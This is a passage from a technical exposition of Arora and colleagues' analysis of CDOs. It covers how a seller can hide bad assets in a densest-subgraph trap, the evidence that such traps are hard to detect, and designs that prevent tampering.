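With *δ* = 0.9, *q* is (*f*/*f*₀)^(−10), so a seller whose products are 1 percent better than the worst case has to keep nearly 10 percent of them. Arora and colleagues work through an example with this *δ* and *n* = 0.1*N*. They now count a good class as worth 1 rather than 1/2, so *x* lies between 0.8*N* and *N*. A seller in the middle, with *x* = 0.9*N*, would gain 0.09*N* if buyers knew everything, and he loses that gain if he sells nothing.

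| What he sells | Worst payoff *f*₀ | His payoff *f* | Fraction sold | Loss, as a share of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | 0.8*N* | 0.9*N* | 31% | 6.23% |
| One tranched CDO | 0.8*N* | 0.8*N* | 100% | about 1% |
| Many binary CDOs, unbounded buyers | 0.75*N* | 0.76*N* | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many binary CDOs, bounded buyers | 0.6*N* | 0.8*N* | 6% | 8.54% |
| Nothing | – | – | 0% | 9% |

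The loss of 1 percent with a single CDO is the smallest possible. DeMarzo shows that a seller cannot gain more from any security than (1 − *δ*) times the worst-case value of the assets, which is 0.08*N* here. If a security allowed a larger gain, a seller with the worst assets would offer it too.

With many CDOs, computing power determines which payoffs the buyer has to consider. An unbounded buyer who finds no trap knows the payoff lies in a narrow range, but a bounded buyer also has to consider the payoff of a trapped portfolio, which lowers *f*₀. The seller in the example then has to keep 94 percent of his products to show that they are good, and he is worse off than he would be without derivatives.

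But Arora and colleagues assume the sizes of the payoff ranges in both cases, 0.01*N* for one buyer and 0.2*N* for the other. Their theorems establish only how fast each range grows with the portfolio. The example also has two inconsistencies. The losses of 2.34 and 8.54 percent require the seller's products to have the highest payoff in the range, which should belong to a seller with no lemons. If his payoff is in the middle, as his assets are, the losses are 1.94 and 7.50 percent. The top of the range should also be the same for both buyers, since a seller with no lemons has none to hide, but it is 0.76*N* in one case and 0.8*N* in the other.

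These corrections leave the order of the results unchanged, but they show how much the comparison with direct sale depends on the size of the trap. If the top of the range is 0.76*N* for both buyers and the seller is in the middle, selling many CDOs is worse for him than direct sale only when a trap could lower the payoff by more than about 0.12*N*.

The formula also leaves out the probability of the worst possible payoff and uses only its size, so honest sellers lose as much when one seller in a million plants a trap as when half of them do. DeMarzo calls this feature of signaling models "concerning", and he later derives the worst case from the wider market instead of assuming it.

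### The same terms for every product

Arora and colleagues need the Symmetry Assumption to apply DeMarzo's formula to many products. Under this assumption, all *M* products have the same structure, and the seller keeps the same fraction of each. Without it, he might signal through differences in structure or in the fraction he keeps, for example by keeping more of the products he knows to be clean.

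Arora and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that equal treatment is the seller's best strategy. They discuss two alternatives. In the first, the seller puts all the lemons in a separate portfolio, gives it away and negotiates only over the rest. This does not help him, because the price depends on the worst payoff *f*₀, and giving away bad assets changes only the best payoff. In the second, he divides the products into two portfolios of equal size and keeps a different fraction of each. They report that he does best when the two fractions are equal.

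DeMarzo shows that an informed seller does better to sell assets one at a time than as a simple pool, but his proof requires that the worst possible pool be a pool of the worst possible assets. He notes that this condition may fail for a credit card company if investors know how many accounts are bad and only the company knows which. If the result held for products too, the seller should instead set a different fraction for each.

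A trap is a case of this kind, because the seller has enough lemons to trap any single product but not all of them. In the earlier example, a clean binary product is worth about 740 times as much as a trapped one. If the seller vouched for each product separately, with *δ* = 0.9, he would have to keep practically all of each clean binary product, but could sell about 73 percent of each tranched one. If he instead offers the same fraction of everything, buyers need to worry about only 158 products in 100,000, and he can sell about 98 percent of the binary products and nearly all of the tranched ones.

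The Symmetry Assumption therefore does well against the most obvious alternative. The seller could also choose something between the two extremes, sorting his products into several groups with different terms for each. The example of two equal portfolios covers only a small part of these arrangements.

### A ranking of complexity

Traders regard a CDO-squared as more complex than a CDO, and a CDO-cubed as more complex still. Brunnermeier and the economist Martin Oehmke looked for a measure that would capture this intuition. According to the 2011 account, they pointed out that counting layers gives strange results. Shares in investment banks would rank among the most complex securities because the banks hold CDO-squareds among many other assets, yet people trade those shares easily every day.

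Arora and colleagues propose ranking products by the lemon cost that complexity adds, though they call the ranking incomplete in their slides. Binary CDOs rank well above tranched CDOs, and binary CDO-squareds rank well above both. A binary CDO also ranks above a tranched CDO-squared, because the abrupt drop in its payoff adds more to the lemon cost than a second round of pooling does.

The 2011 account says that the ranking confirms the traders' view of CDO-squareds, which is true for binary products. For tranched products, which are far more common, the trapped cost is of the same order with one layer as with two, so the cost of complexity hardly distinguishes them. A second layer greatly raises only the ratio of trapped to clean costs, because the clean cost falls to almost nothing. The account extends the claim to CDO-cubeds, but the 2012 version has no theorem for these, only a remark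 that similar methods would apply.

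## Why the trap is thought to be undetectable

The losses calculated so far depend on a bounded buyer missing a trap of about *n*√(*M*/*N*) products. Nobody has proved that he must miss it, but Arora and colleagues assume he will because every fast detection method they knew of fails against traps of this size.

### The densest subgraph assumption

In the 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the seller makes a portfolio in one of two ways, and the buyer has to determine which. Under random pooling, *R*, each of the *M* products draws *D* of the *N* classes at random. Under planting, *P*, *m* randomly chosen products each draw *d* of their *D* classes from a secret random group of 2*n* classes. The seller adjusts the other products, as described earlier, so that every class still appears about equally often.

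A buyer's *advantage* is the probability that he answers "planted" for a portfolio from *P*, minus the probability that he gives the same answer for one from *R*. Pure guessing has an advantage of zero. The densest subgraph assumption states that no polynomial-time method can keep its advantage above a fixed positive number as the portfolio grows, provided that

- *N* = o(*MD*);
- (*md*²/*n*)² = o(*MD*²/*N*);
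- *n* is at least *N*^(0.5+*δ*) and *m* is at least *M*^(0.5+*δ*), for some positive *δ*;
- *d* is no larger than √*D*, apart from logarithmic factors.

Here *f* = o(*g*) means that *f*/*g* tends to zero. (This *δ* has nothing to do with the discount factor in DeMarzo's model.)

The first condition is only that each class supplies many assets. The second limits the size of the trap. If *d*² is about *D*, the second condition becomes (*mD*/*n*)² ≪ *MD*²/*N*, or *m* ≪ *n*√(*M*/*N*), which is the limit used in the cost calculations.

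The October 2009 version had only the first two conditions. Arora and colleagues say they chose almost the strongest assumption consistent with known algorithms, since they were not proposing a cipher that people would have to rely on. If someone finds a better algorithm, the seller will have to plant smaller traps, which will lower the lemon cost.

### Why NP-completeness is not the reason

The mistaken claim that the buyer faces an NP-complete problem came from Andrew Appel's post for CITP, which Boing Boing's *complex derivatives* (2009) passed on to a wider audience. The problem he named, densest subgraph, is to find the *k* points in a graph with the most edges among them, for a given number *k*. It is indeed NP-hard, because a method that solved it for every graph could also find cliques, groups in which every point has an edge to every other, and finding cliques is a classic NP-complete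 problem.

But the hardness of the general problem does not show that the buyer's version is hard. Keith Irwin, a commenter on the post, pointed out that Arora and colleagues had reduced the buyer's problem to an NP-complete one, not the other way round. Their reduction shows that a buyer who could solve every densest-subgraph problem would catch the seller, but a much weaker method that works only on portfolios of this kind might also be enough.

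Buyers might therefore be able to detect every trap even if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a buyer could search for the dense subgraph in polynomial time, and finding one would expose the trap, because random portfolios of the right shape almost never contain one. The assumption is thus stronger than P ≠ NP, and researchers have spent far less time trying to refute it.

The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* accepts "a more specialized assumption" in order to show that realistic products are hard to price. It explains that pooling many assets naturally produces random graphs.

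A polynomial-time method can solve the "max density subgraph" problem, which is to find the group of points, of any size, with the highest ratio of edges to points. *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes this problem from the version in which the group must have a fixed size *k*.

The easy version does not help the buyer. The example in the previous section had a million classes and 100,000 products of 10,000 assets each. The whole portfolio has a billion edges and 1.1 million points, or about 909 edges per point. The trap of 158 products and 1,000 lemon classes has about 110,600 planted edges, or only about 96 per point, so the method would return nearly the entire portfolio. To have any chance of finding the trap, a buyer has to restrict the search to small groups, and that restriction makes the problem hard.

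### Counting edges, shared classes and cycles

The seller has already defeated the simplest test, which is to count the edges at each point (its *degree*). The buyer can also compare products in pairs. In a random portfolio, two products share *D*²/*N* classes on average, with a standard deviation of about *D*/√*N*. Two trapped products share about *d*²/(2*n*) more, because they draw on the same lemons. If *d* is about √*D*, this excess is about *D*/(2*n*), which is too small to distinguish from chance variation once *n* is well above √*N*. This is why the assumption sets a lower limit on *n*.

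The trap in the earlier example fails this test. Two ordinary pools share 100 classes, give or take 10, while two trapped pools share about 580. A computer could compare all five billion pairs and immediately find the 158 trapped products. The formula *n*√(*M*/*N*) allowed a trap of that size, but the assumption didn't cover it because *n* was only 500, below the square root of a million, which is 1,000. The example still shows correctly what an undetected trap would cost, even though this one would be detected.

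Even when no single pair looks suspicious, the pairs together may. One way to add up the evidence is to count *4-cycles*. A 4-cycle consists of two products and two classes, with both products drawing on both classes. There are about *M*²/2 pairs of products and *N*²/2 pairs of classes, and each of the four edges is present with probability *D*/*N*. A random portfolio therefore has about

(*M*²/2)(*N*²/2)(*D*/*N*)⁴ = *M*²*D*⁴/(4*N*²)

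of these cycles. If they occur more or less independently, the standard deviation is the square root of this number, *MD*²/(2*N*). The same calculation for *m* products and 2*n* lemon classes gives *m*²*d*⁴/(16*n*²) extra cycles. Apart from constants, the trap is hidden when (*md*²/*n*)² is much smaller than *MD*²/*N*. This is the second condition of the assumption.

Counting longer cycles doesn't make the trap any easier to detect. For cycles that pass through *k* products and *k* classes, the trap adds about (*md*²/2*n*)^*k* and the chance variation is about (*MD*²/*N*)^(*k*/2), again leaving out constants. Raising both to the power 2/*k* gives the same comparison as before.

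### Semidefinite programming

To find the densest group of *m* products and 2*n* classes exactly, a buyer has to decide whether each product and class belongs to the group. Semidefinite programming replaces these yes-or-no decisions with vectors, which can vary continuously, and a computer can solve the resulting problem in polynomial time. Since every real group is still among the allowed solutions, the answer is an upper limit on how many edges any group of that size can have.

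For a random portfolio, Arora and colleagues put this limit at about √(*Dmn*). The trap has *md* edges. If *md* is larger than √(*Dmn*), the trapped portfolio must have a higher limit than the random one, and the buyer can tell the two apart. With *d* at about √*D*, *md* is larger only when *m* is larger than *n*. The number of products in the seller's trap, *m*, is about *n*√(*M*/*N*), which is less than *n* whenever there are more classes than products.

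### Log-density

The best algorithm at the time, by Bhaskara and colleagues, compares graphs by their *log-density*. If a graph has *V* points and each has about *V*^*α* neighbours, its log-density is *α*. The algorithm can distinguish a random graph of log-density *α* from one that contains a planted group of log-density *β*, whenever *β* is greater than *α*. Its running time is *V* to a power of order 1/(*β* − *α*), which is polynomial for any fixed gap between *α* and *β* but grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

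Their example of a random graph with log-density 2/3 shows how the method works. Each point has about *V*^(2/3) neighbours, so two given points are neighbours with probability *V*^(−1/3), and a given point is a neighbour of all three members of a given trio with probability 1/*V*. With *V* points, a trio has about one common neighbour on average, and almost certainly no trio has more than a small multiple of log *V*.

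Now suppose the graph contains *k* planted points, each with *k*^(2/3+*ε*) neighbours within the group. Each point is a common neighbour of about *k*^(2+3*ε*) trios, for a total of about *k*^(3+3*ε*) across the group. But the group has only about *k*³ trios, so some trio must have at least *k*^(3*ε*) common neighbours. For large *k* this is far more than log *V*, and a buyer who checks every trio will find it. For other log-densities, Bhaskara and colleagues replace the common neighbour with a caterpillar, a longer tree made of a path with single edges hanging from it.

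The algorithm does not apply directly to a graph with two separate rows of points. To be safe, Arora and colleagues still require the trap to have a lower log-density than the portfolio in both rows:

log *d*/log *m* < log *D*/log *M* and log *d*/log *n* < log *D*/log *N*.

When *d* = √*D*, log *d* is half of log *D*, and the two inequalities reduce to *m* > √*M* and *n* > √*N*. These are the assumption's size conditions without the small margin *δ*.

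Log-density is not the best guide to whether planted groups this large can be detected. Bhaskara and colleagues show that when a group has more than √*V* points, methods based on eigenvalues or semidefinite programming can detect groups with lower densities than their own algorithm can. The seller's trap is in this range, so his limiting condition is the one on (*md*²/*n*)².

They also show that a buyer can detect a trap somewhat below the log-density threshold in roughly 2^(*V*^(*cε*)) time, where *ε* measures how far below the threshold the trap is and *c* is a constant. This is more than polynomial but much less than the time needed to check every group. They cite the 2009 result as a reason to be interested in such algorithms. The assumption rules out only polynomial-time detection, so a buyer with a portfolio of moderate size might be able to run a slower method.

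### The sample portfolio

In their theorems on CDO-squareds, Arora and colleagues use the sizes *M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *n* = *N*^0.8, *m* = *N*^0.7 and *d* = 6√*D*, which they say seem difficult for current algorithms. The right-hand side of the second condition is then

*MD*²/*N* = *N*^(0.8+0.6−1) = *N*^0.4.

The left side is the square of *md*²/*n*. Since *md*²/*n* is 36*N*^(0.7+0.3−0.8) = 36*N*^0.2, the left side is 1,296*N*^0.4. The assumption requires it to become negligible compared with the right side, but it is 1,296 times as large for every *N*. The exponents match because *m* was chosen to be as large as possible, which put it at the edge of the assumption.

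A buyer could take advantage of the extra 4-cycles that the trap creates. The trap adds about 81*N*^0.4 of them to a count with a standard deviation of about *N*^0.4/2, an excess of about 160 standard deviations.

Making *m* slightly smaller fixes the problem. Any exponent below 0.7 satisfies the assumption in the limit, and the lemon cost falls only by a small power of *N*. The exponent must also stay above 0.65, because an unbounded buyer can recognize the trap only if *md* is much larger than *n*. But even with an exponent close to 0.65, constant factors keep the excess above one standard deviation until *N* exceeds about 10²².

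The 2012 version also makes a mistake in its analysis of 4-cycles. It gives the variance of the count as *M*³*D*⁷/*N*⁴, which is *N*^0.5 for the sample portfolio. If that were right, a buyer could detect every trap with an exponent between 0.65 and 0.7. The formula includes the variation from pairs of cycles that share an edge but omits the variation of individual cycles, which is of order *M*²*D*⁴/*N*², or *N*^0.8. Adding this term makes the threshold agree with the one in the assumption.

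### Evidence since 2010

Researchers have since developed more systematic ways to argue that a planted structure is hard to detect, such as the method of low-degree polynomials. In this method, each possible edge has a variable that equals 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is not. The product of the four variables in a 4-cycle is 1 only if the whole cycle is present, so adding up these products counts the 4-cycles. More generally, a polynomial of degree *k* in these variables is a weighted count of patterns with at most *k* edges. The buyer's tests based on edges, shared classes and cycles are all of this form.

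To apply the method, a researcher tries to prove that no low-degree polynomial separates the two distributions. A polynomial separates them if its average differs between them by more than its chance variation. Extending the result from polynomials to all fast algorithms relies on a conjecture. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) states it for polynomials of degree about log *n*, where *n* is the number of points. If these polynomials fail to separate the distributions, the conjecture implies that every polynomial-time test fails too.

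That paper uses the method to study planted subgraphs of any shape. In dense graphs, it considers a slow test that scans for the planted structure and two fast tests that use the total number of edges and the largest degree. Neither fast test works against the seller of CDOs, because his planting leaves the total unchanged and the degrees almost unchanged. A hardness result for graphs in which planting adds edges therefore does not automatically apply to his portfolio.

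For planted groups with fewer than √*V* points, *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2023) shows that low-degree tests fail below the log-density threshold. The proof has to exclude certain rare planted graphs that would otherwise distort the averages. The algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues succeeds above the threshold, so the threshold is exact for this class of tests. Together, these results are good evidence that groups this small are hard to detect below the threshold. But the seller's trap has more than √*V* points, and at that size the log-density threshold no longer determines whether a group can be detected.

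*Planted Bipartite Graph Detection* (2023) studies a bipartite graph planted inside an ordinary random graph, which has a single set of points. Planting adds edges without removing any elsewhere. The paper finds low-degree evidence that detection is hard in part of this model. Like the other two papers, it does not cover a bipartite portfolio in which the seller has matched the degrees.

The cycle calculation above shows that cycles of every fixed length stop revealing the trap at the same threshold. This is a first step toward a low-degree result for the seller's own distribution, but a full result would also have to cover every other small pattern.

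Another approach is to prove that a particular family of algorithms fails. *Planted Bipartite Graph Detection* lists several families that provably fail on various planted problems. One is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger and more accurate semidefinite programs. Arora and colleagues considered only a simple semidefinite program, so a proof that the higher levels also fail on degree-matched portfolios would strengthen their case considerably. Results for other planted problems make such a failure plausible but do not prove it.

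A reduction can also show that one problem is hard if another is. The usual starting point is the *planted clique* problem, which is to tell a random graph from one in which someone has secretly added every missing edge within a small group of vertices. Suppose a fast procedure turns planted-clique graphs into graphs with a planted dense subgraph, and untouched graphs into random ones. Anyone who can detect the dense subgraph can then detect the clique. Researchers have found such reductions for ordinary random graphs. To support the 2009 result, a reduction would have to produce a bipartite graph with the right sizes, in which planting does not disturb the degrees.

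Benny Applebaum, Barak and Avi Wigderson had proposed a public-key cryptosystem that also relied partly on the difficulty of finding a planted dense subgraph. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. The 2011 account cites their cryptosystem in support of the conjecture. But Arora and colleagues note in 2012 that it uses smaller planted graphs and needs a second assumption. An attack on it might therefore fail to detect the seller's trap, and the absence of an attack would be only weak evidence that traps as large as his are undetectable.

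### Hard problems in practice

Programs routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems, and early readers wondered whether they could also detect the trap. Irwin argued in the comments at CITP that an exponential running time does not matter if real portfolios are small enough. He wanted the authors to collect figures from the industry and measure how long detection takes. He also suggested that buyers might not need the exact price if they could compute a good approximation.

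Barak agreed that the paper contained no thorough study of actual derivatives, but argued that if a problem is intractable in a simple model, real-world complications would be expected to make it harder. His argument is reasonable for pricing, but it is not a theorem, and a real buyer may have clues that the model leaves out. The average-case assumption answers part of Irwin's objection, because it concerns the portfolios that the seller would produce.

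A trapped portfolio is worth less than a random one, so even an approximate price would distinguish *P* from *R* if it were accurate enough to reveal the difference. If the assumption is true, no fast method can produce such an estimate. A rougher estimate might still be useful for other purposes, but it would not protect the buyer from the trap.

In 2009, Abraham Flaxman proposed a public test in Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*. Mike Trick had remarked that computers can often solve NP-hard problems. Flaxman replied that the paper depends on average-case hardness, and he published a short program so that anyone could try to refute that assumption. The program generates portfolios of 1,000 products and 1,000 classes, with 500 classes in each product. In the planted version, it hides 25 products that each draw 15 classes from a secret group of 25. Flaxman wrote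 that nobody could tell planted portfolios from the others more accurately than by flipping a coin, though he added that a clever algorithm might prove the assumption false the next day.

None of the four comments under the post contains a solution. One suggests a method from research on planted cliques, and another provides graphs for readers who do not want to run the program.

But the way this program builds the graph makes the trap detectable by counting edges. For each hidden product, it selects 485 classes at random and then 15 from the secret group, without checking for repeats. Usually about seven of the 15 are repeats, and the graph records a repeated edge only once. The hidden products therefore have about 493 edges each, while all the others have exactly 500.

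If the program avoided repeats, the challenge would have the opposite fault, because even a buyer with unlimited computing power would learn little by finding a pair of groups as dense as the planted one. A random product already draws 12 or 13 classes from any group of 25, and a hidden one would draw about 20. In groups this small, that difference is not enough to distinguish the planted pair, since a random portfolio of this size contains roughly 10⁴⁷ pairs that are at least as dense. The challenge therefore cannot show whether limits on computing power protect the seller. A fair test would need a trap that an exhaustive search could detect but the known fast methods could not.

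Buyers at the time were not using even the known fast methods. Barak wrote at CITP that people in the industry used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random defaults many times and averages the payoffs. A simulation that also chooses the lemons at random will almost never choose the classes the seller concentrated, so it values a trapped portfolio much like a clean one. Arora and colleagues add that semidefinite programming runs in polynomial time but is hard to carry out on large portfolios, and that banks might consider it too slow. A seller facing such buyers could have planted traps much larger than the assumption allows.

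## Proving tampering afterwards, and designs that prevent it

A buyer who fails to detect tampering at the time of sale can look for it again once the assets have paid or defaulted. Arora and colleagues call detection before the outcomes are known *ex ante* and detection afterwards *ex post*. Many American states have lemon laws, which entitle the buyer of a defective car to a refund. A similar law for derivatives might deter sellers from tampering, but only if cheated buyers could prove it.

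### When the outcomes expose the trap

In the basic model, the buyer can easily prove tampering afterwards, because no asset in a lemon class ever pays. A good class of 1,000 assets has only about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of paying nothing. The buyer therefore lists the classes that paid nothing and counts how many assets in each product's pool came from them. In the earlier example with a million classes, an honest pool has about 10 such assets and a trapped pool has at least 700.

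Even without the records of the classes, the buyer can detect the tampering from the failed products. With *b* = 400, only about five of the 100,000 products in that example would fail if the seller had pooled at random. Nearly all the failed products therefore belong to the trap, and the buyer only has to look for the classes they have in common.

The seller can also make the tampering detectable by putting too many lemons in a pool. A trapped pool has about (*D* + *d*)/2 defaults, and if *d* is large enough, no clean pool will have that many by chance. In the 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora and colleagues therefore keep *d* below 2√(*D* log *M*), which is about 680 in the example. With 700 lemons, which is over this limit, about half of the trapped pools would have more than 5,350 defaults, and almost certainly none of the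 clean ones would.

So a seller who fears a lawsuit has to keep *d* small and set *b* low enough that many clean products fail too. He also needs lemons that do not all default.

### Lemons that resemble good assets

Arora and colleagues describe a variant in which each class has its own default rate. The rate is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80 percent for good classes, and anything from 50 to 80 percent for lemon classes. On average, assets in good classes then default half the time, as before, and those in lemon classes 65 percent of the time.

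If the classes are large, the buyer can afterwards measure each rate quite accurately and rule out any class with a rate below 0.5. But half of the good classes have rates above 0.5, and within that range they look exactly like lemons. Even complete knowledge of the outcomes therefore only halves the number of suspects. If one class in 1,000 is a lemon, then about one in 500 of the remaining suspects is.

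With this disguise, the seller needs 3.3 times as many of these lemons in each trapped pool as he would need of worthless ones. The evidence from 4-cycles depends on *md*²/*n*, so to keep that number the same he has to trap about one-eleventh as many products. The asymptotic results ignore these constant factors.

### Theorems 10 and 11

The 2012 version has two theorems about detecting tampering afterwards. Both start from what Arora and colleagues call the added dense subgraph search problem, and neither follows from the densest subgraph assumption. In this problem, each product draws a random number of assets from a geometric distribution with an average of *D*. This is the number of tosses before a coin first comes up "stop", if the chance of "stop" is about 1/*D*. The seller then adds *d* edges from each of *m* products to a secret group of lemons, without removing any edges to compensate.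 The buyer has to find that group, or another of the same size with far more than *n* edges.

Theorem 10 states that if this problem is hard, it remains hard when the buyer knows which assets defaulted. Here the bottom row of the graph consists of single assets, as in the 2009 model. Half of them default, including all the lemons.

The proof turns a fast method for finding traps after the outcomes are known (ex post) into one that finds them beforehand (ex ante). The new method starts with a portfolio of *N* assets without outcomes and labels every asset as defaulted. It then adds *N* new assets, labels them as paid, and gives each product about as many new assets as it had old ones. The result is meant to look like a portfolio of 2*N* assets after the outcomes, so the ex post method should find the trap in it, which is also the trap in the original portfolio. The outcomes therefore let the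 buyer cross off the assets that paid, but leave him with the original problem at half the size. The geometric distribution makes it possible to add the new assets by tossing coins, without knowing how the seller drew the old ones.

The published sketch of this proof does not account for the surplus of defaults that makes a trapped product fail. The procedure cannot distinguish planted edges from ordinary ones, so it also gives each trapped product about *d* extra paying assets to match its *d* lemons, which cancels the surplus. In a real trapped portfolio the surplus remains, and the buyer can use it as a clue by ignoring every product that paid.

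With *b* = 3√*D*, only about one clean product in 740 fails. By examining only the failures, the buyer can shrink the portfolio by a factor of up to 740, which lowers the limit of *n*√(*M*/*N*) on a hidden trap by the square root of that factor, up to about 27. This constant factor does not refute the conjecture for very large markets, but a complete proof would probably have to assume that the trap is hard to find among the failed products alone.

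Theorem 11 extends the result to classes with varying default rates, but it relies on Theorem 10 and so has the same gap. It requires that the average rates of lemons and good classes differ by a constant, and that the probability density for good classes be at least half the density for lemons at every rate. A good class's rate can therefore be thought of as depending on a coin toss, with heads meaning that the rate is drawn from the same distribution as a lemon's. The variant above just meets the density condition, since the density is 1/0.6 for good classes and 1/0.3 for lemons. In that variant, tails means that the rate is drawn from between 0.2 and 0.5. A buyer who saw every toss could clear the classes that got tails, but could not tell the rest from lemons.

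Both theorems require *b* to be a fixed multiple of √*D*, so that enough clean products fail. This weakens the result for binary CDOs, because scattered lemons also become expensive, as in the earlier example with *b* = 300. Their cost grows like *n*√*D*, while the cost of the trap grows like *n*√(*N*/*M*). If *M*√*D* is greater than *N*, as Arora and colleagues require, the cost of scattered lemons grows faster. In a big enough market, honest pooling would therefore account for most of the buyer's loss. The binary CDO-squared does not have this problem, and its lemon costs stay the same.

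### Detecting a trap without finding it

Arora and colleagues claim only that the buyer in Theorem 11 cannot find the trap in a portfolio, not that he cannot tell a trapped portfolio from an honest one.

In the model behind the theorems, telling the two apart is easy because the seller does nothing to hide the extra edges. With the sample sizes from the previous section (*M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *n* = *N*^0.8, *m* = *N*^0.7), the trap adds about 6*N*^0.85 edges, while the total varies by chance by only about *N*^0.7. Finding the trap can be hard only if it is smaller, because at this size each lemon class would have about three standard deviations more edges than a typical class.

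The binary CDO-squared most clearly shows the difference between detecting a trap and finding the trapped products. An honest portfolio almost never crosses the outer threshold by chance, so if the product fails, the failure is nearly conclusive evidence of a trap, provided the model is right. The buyer still doesn't know which products are trapped.

He would need that list in court. The seller could blame a high number of failures on a recession, since real defaults are not independent. He could not blame a recession for a dense subgraph, because he chose the pools before anyone knew the outcomes. (An employee who knew where the trap was could settle the matter, since anyone can check a dense subgraph by counting its edges.)

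Early descriptions of the result claimed more. Boing Boing wrote that "you literally can't tell" whether a security is being tampered with as it pays off. Lipton subtitled his post "How to create 'bad' derivatives that cannot be detected". Arora and colleagues wrote in their slides that a buyer seems to have no way to prove in court that the seller cheated, which they called a "surprising and devastating answer".

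The introduction to the October 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* says that, for suitable parameters, the buyer cannot detect the tampering even afterwards (ex post). The appendix to that version contains Theorem 10 but not Theorem 11, and says the paper has no formal results for the ex post model. The 2012 version more carefully says that tampering "seems undetectable" ex post in some models.

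Arora and colleagues also point out that their theory would be hard to test if tampering cannot be detected afterwards. An economist looking for traps in historical data would face the same search as the buyer, with less information, because there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades.

### Fines and public coins

The contract could require the seller to pay a huge fine if anyone finds a subgraph denser than random pooling should produce. Arora and colleagues discuss this remedy and object that an honest seller may not know whether his portfolio contains such a subgraph. The many constraints on how sellers build their pools could create one by accident. A buyer who found it, by luck or with a lot of computation, could then collect the fine from an honest seller.

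Reducing the fine to the price of the product does not help, because a buyer who knew of a dense subgraph could keep quiet and wait. If the assets did well, he would keep the payments, and if they did badly, he would reveal the subgraph and get his money back.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the constraints make the pools differ from random ones. If the seller pools at random, an accidental trap is extremely unlikely by Theorem 2, and he can safely agree to the fine. But a fine deters a dishonest seller only if somebody can find his trap, which nobody could do under the conditions of Theorem 11.

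A trusted public authority could instead supply the random numbers that decide which assets go into which pool. The seller could not plant bad assets, and buyers could check the pooling by repeating the calculation. Arora and colleagues raise the same objection to this remedy. If the seller has to adjust the random pools to meet his constraints, they may end up containing an unintended dense subgraph.

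The numbers should come from an authority because a seller who generated them himself, for example by applying a cryptographic function to the current time, could try many timestamps and many ways of naming the assets, then use whichever combination suited him best. David Zuckerman, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes this point and adds that a fixed string, such as the digits of π, does not guarantee fair pools. To stop the seller from trying different combinations, an authority could draw the numbers only after he had published a numbered list of his assets.

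### Payoffs that a few lemons cannot tip

The 2012 version suggests basing payoffs on functions of the *D* outcomes that change only if the seller controls many more assets than the about √*D* lemons that can shift their sum. The trap would then have to be denser, perhaps dense enough for known algorithms to find. The authors say they will describe the construction "in a future paper".

The October 2009 version had already described two such constructions, with proofs. In the simpler one, the product pays if an odd number of its assets pay, a function computer scientists call XOR. If even one asset remains a fair coin toss, the product pays with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the other assets do. If good assets pay 90 percent of the time, 20 of them are enough to keep the probability within 0.6 percentage points of 1/2. The seller would therefore have to fill almost the entire pool with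 lemons, and Arora and colleagues show that the buyer could detect this afterwards.

They also show that he could detect it ex ante by counting 4-cycles, if the trap contains a larger share of the products than of the assets. (Their proof uses the variance formula that omits a term, as the previous section explained, but the conclusion holds with the correct formula too.)

"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" doubts that a derivative based on XOR, where the payout depends on whether the number of defaults is odd or even, would be economically useful. One more default can turn a worthless product into one that pays, and a seller who can influence the last asset after seeing the others can decide whether it pays.

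The other construction is a tree of majorities. It divides the assets into groups of three, takes the majority outcome in each group, then repeats this with the results until one remains. A tree with *k* rounds covers *D* = 3^*k* assets. More payments can never hurt the buyer. To force the final result to fail, the seller has to control two of the three branches at every level, which takes at least 2^*k* lemons, or about *D*^0.63.

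Theorem 8 in that version shows that fewer lemons have a limited effect. If *t* assets are lemons and the others are fair coin tosses, the product fails with probability at most

(1 + *t*/2^*k*)/2.

The proof is by induction. If the three branches fail with probabilities (1 + *a*₁)/2, (1 + *a*₂)/2 and (1 + *a*₃)/2, then their majority fails with probability

1/2 + (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)/4 − *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃/4.

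Dropping the last term gives the bound for a tree with one more round.

For *k* = 8, the pool has 6,561 assets and √*D* is 81. Adding 81 lemons raises the chance of failure from 50 to 84 percent under a simple majority vote, but to at most 66 percent under the tree, where the seller needs 256 lemons to guarantee failure. Since the evidence from 4-cycles grows with *d*², using 256 lemons instead of 81 makes each trapped product ten times as conspicuous, so the seller can hide only a tenth as many.

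Arora and colleagues claim that any significant manipulation of the tree can be detected afterwards if *D* is much larger than (log *M*)³. Their proof assumes that manipulation requires about *D*^(2/3) lemons. The correct exponent is 0.63, which raises the required pool size to about (log *M*)^3.8.

Neither construction gives the buyer a safe product in the basic model, because each pays exactly half the time. The tree pays more often when its assets do. If each asset pays 90 percent of the time, a tree of nine pays 99.8 percent of the time. But Theorem 8 applies only when the assets behave like fair coin tosses. In their slides, Arora and colleagues describe the tree as "very preliminary" and a proof of concept.

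### A graph fixed in advance

Ordinary tranches can also be safe if the seller cannot choose the graph. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes that every seller use a specific published graph known to have no dense part. He first presented the idea at a conference in 2011. The seller still decides which class goes in which position, so he can put his lemons wherever they do the most damage. Buyers only have to compare the portfolio with the published graph, edge by edge, rather than search for a trap. A computer can do this quickly even for a billion edges. A seller might adopt the graph voluntarily to attract buyers, or a regulator might require it.

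Unlike a hardness result, which is stronger in a simple model, a guarantee is stronger in a general one. Zuckerman therefore lets the outcomes depend on a common factor, such as the state of the economy or the housing market. Given this factor, the assets are independent, with one distribution of payments for good assets and another for lemons. Lemons can have some value. He requires only that, whatever the factor, good assets be at least as likely as lemons to reach any given level of payment.

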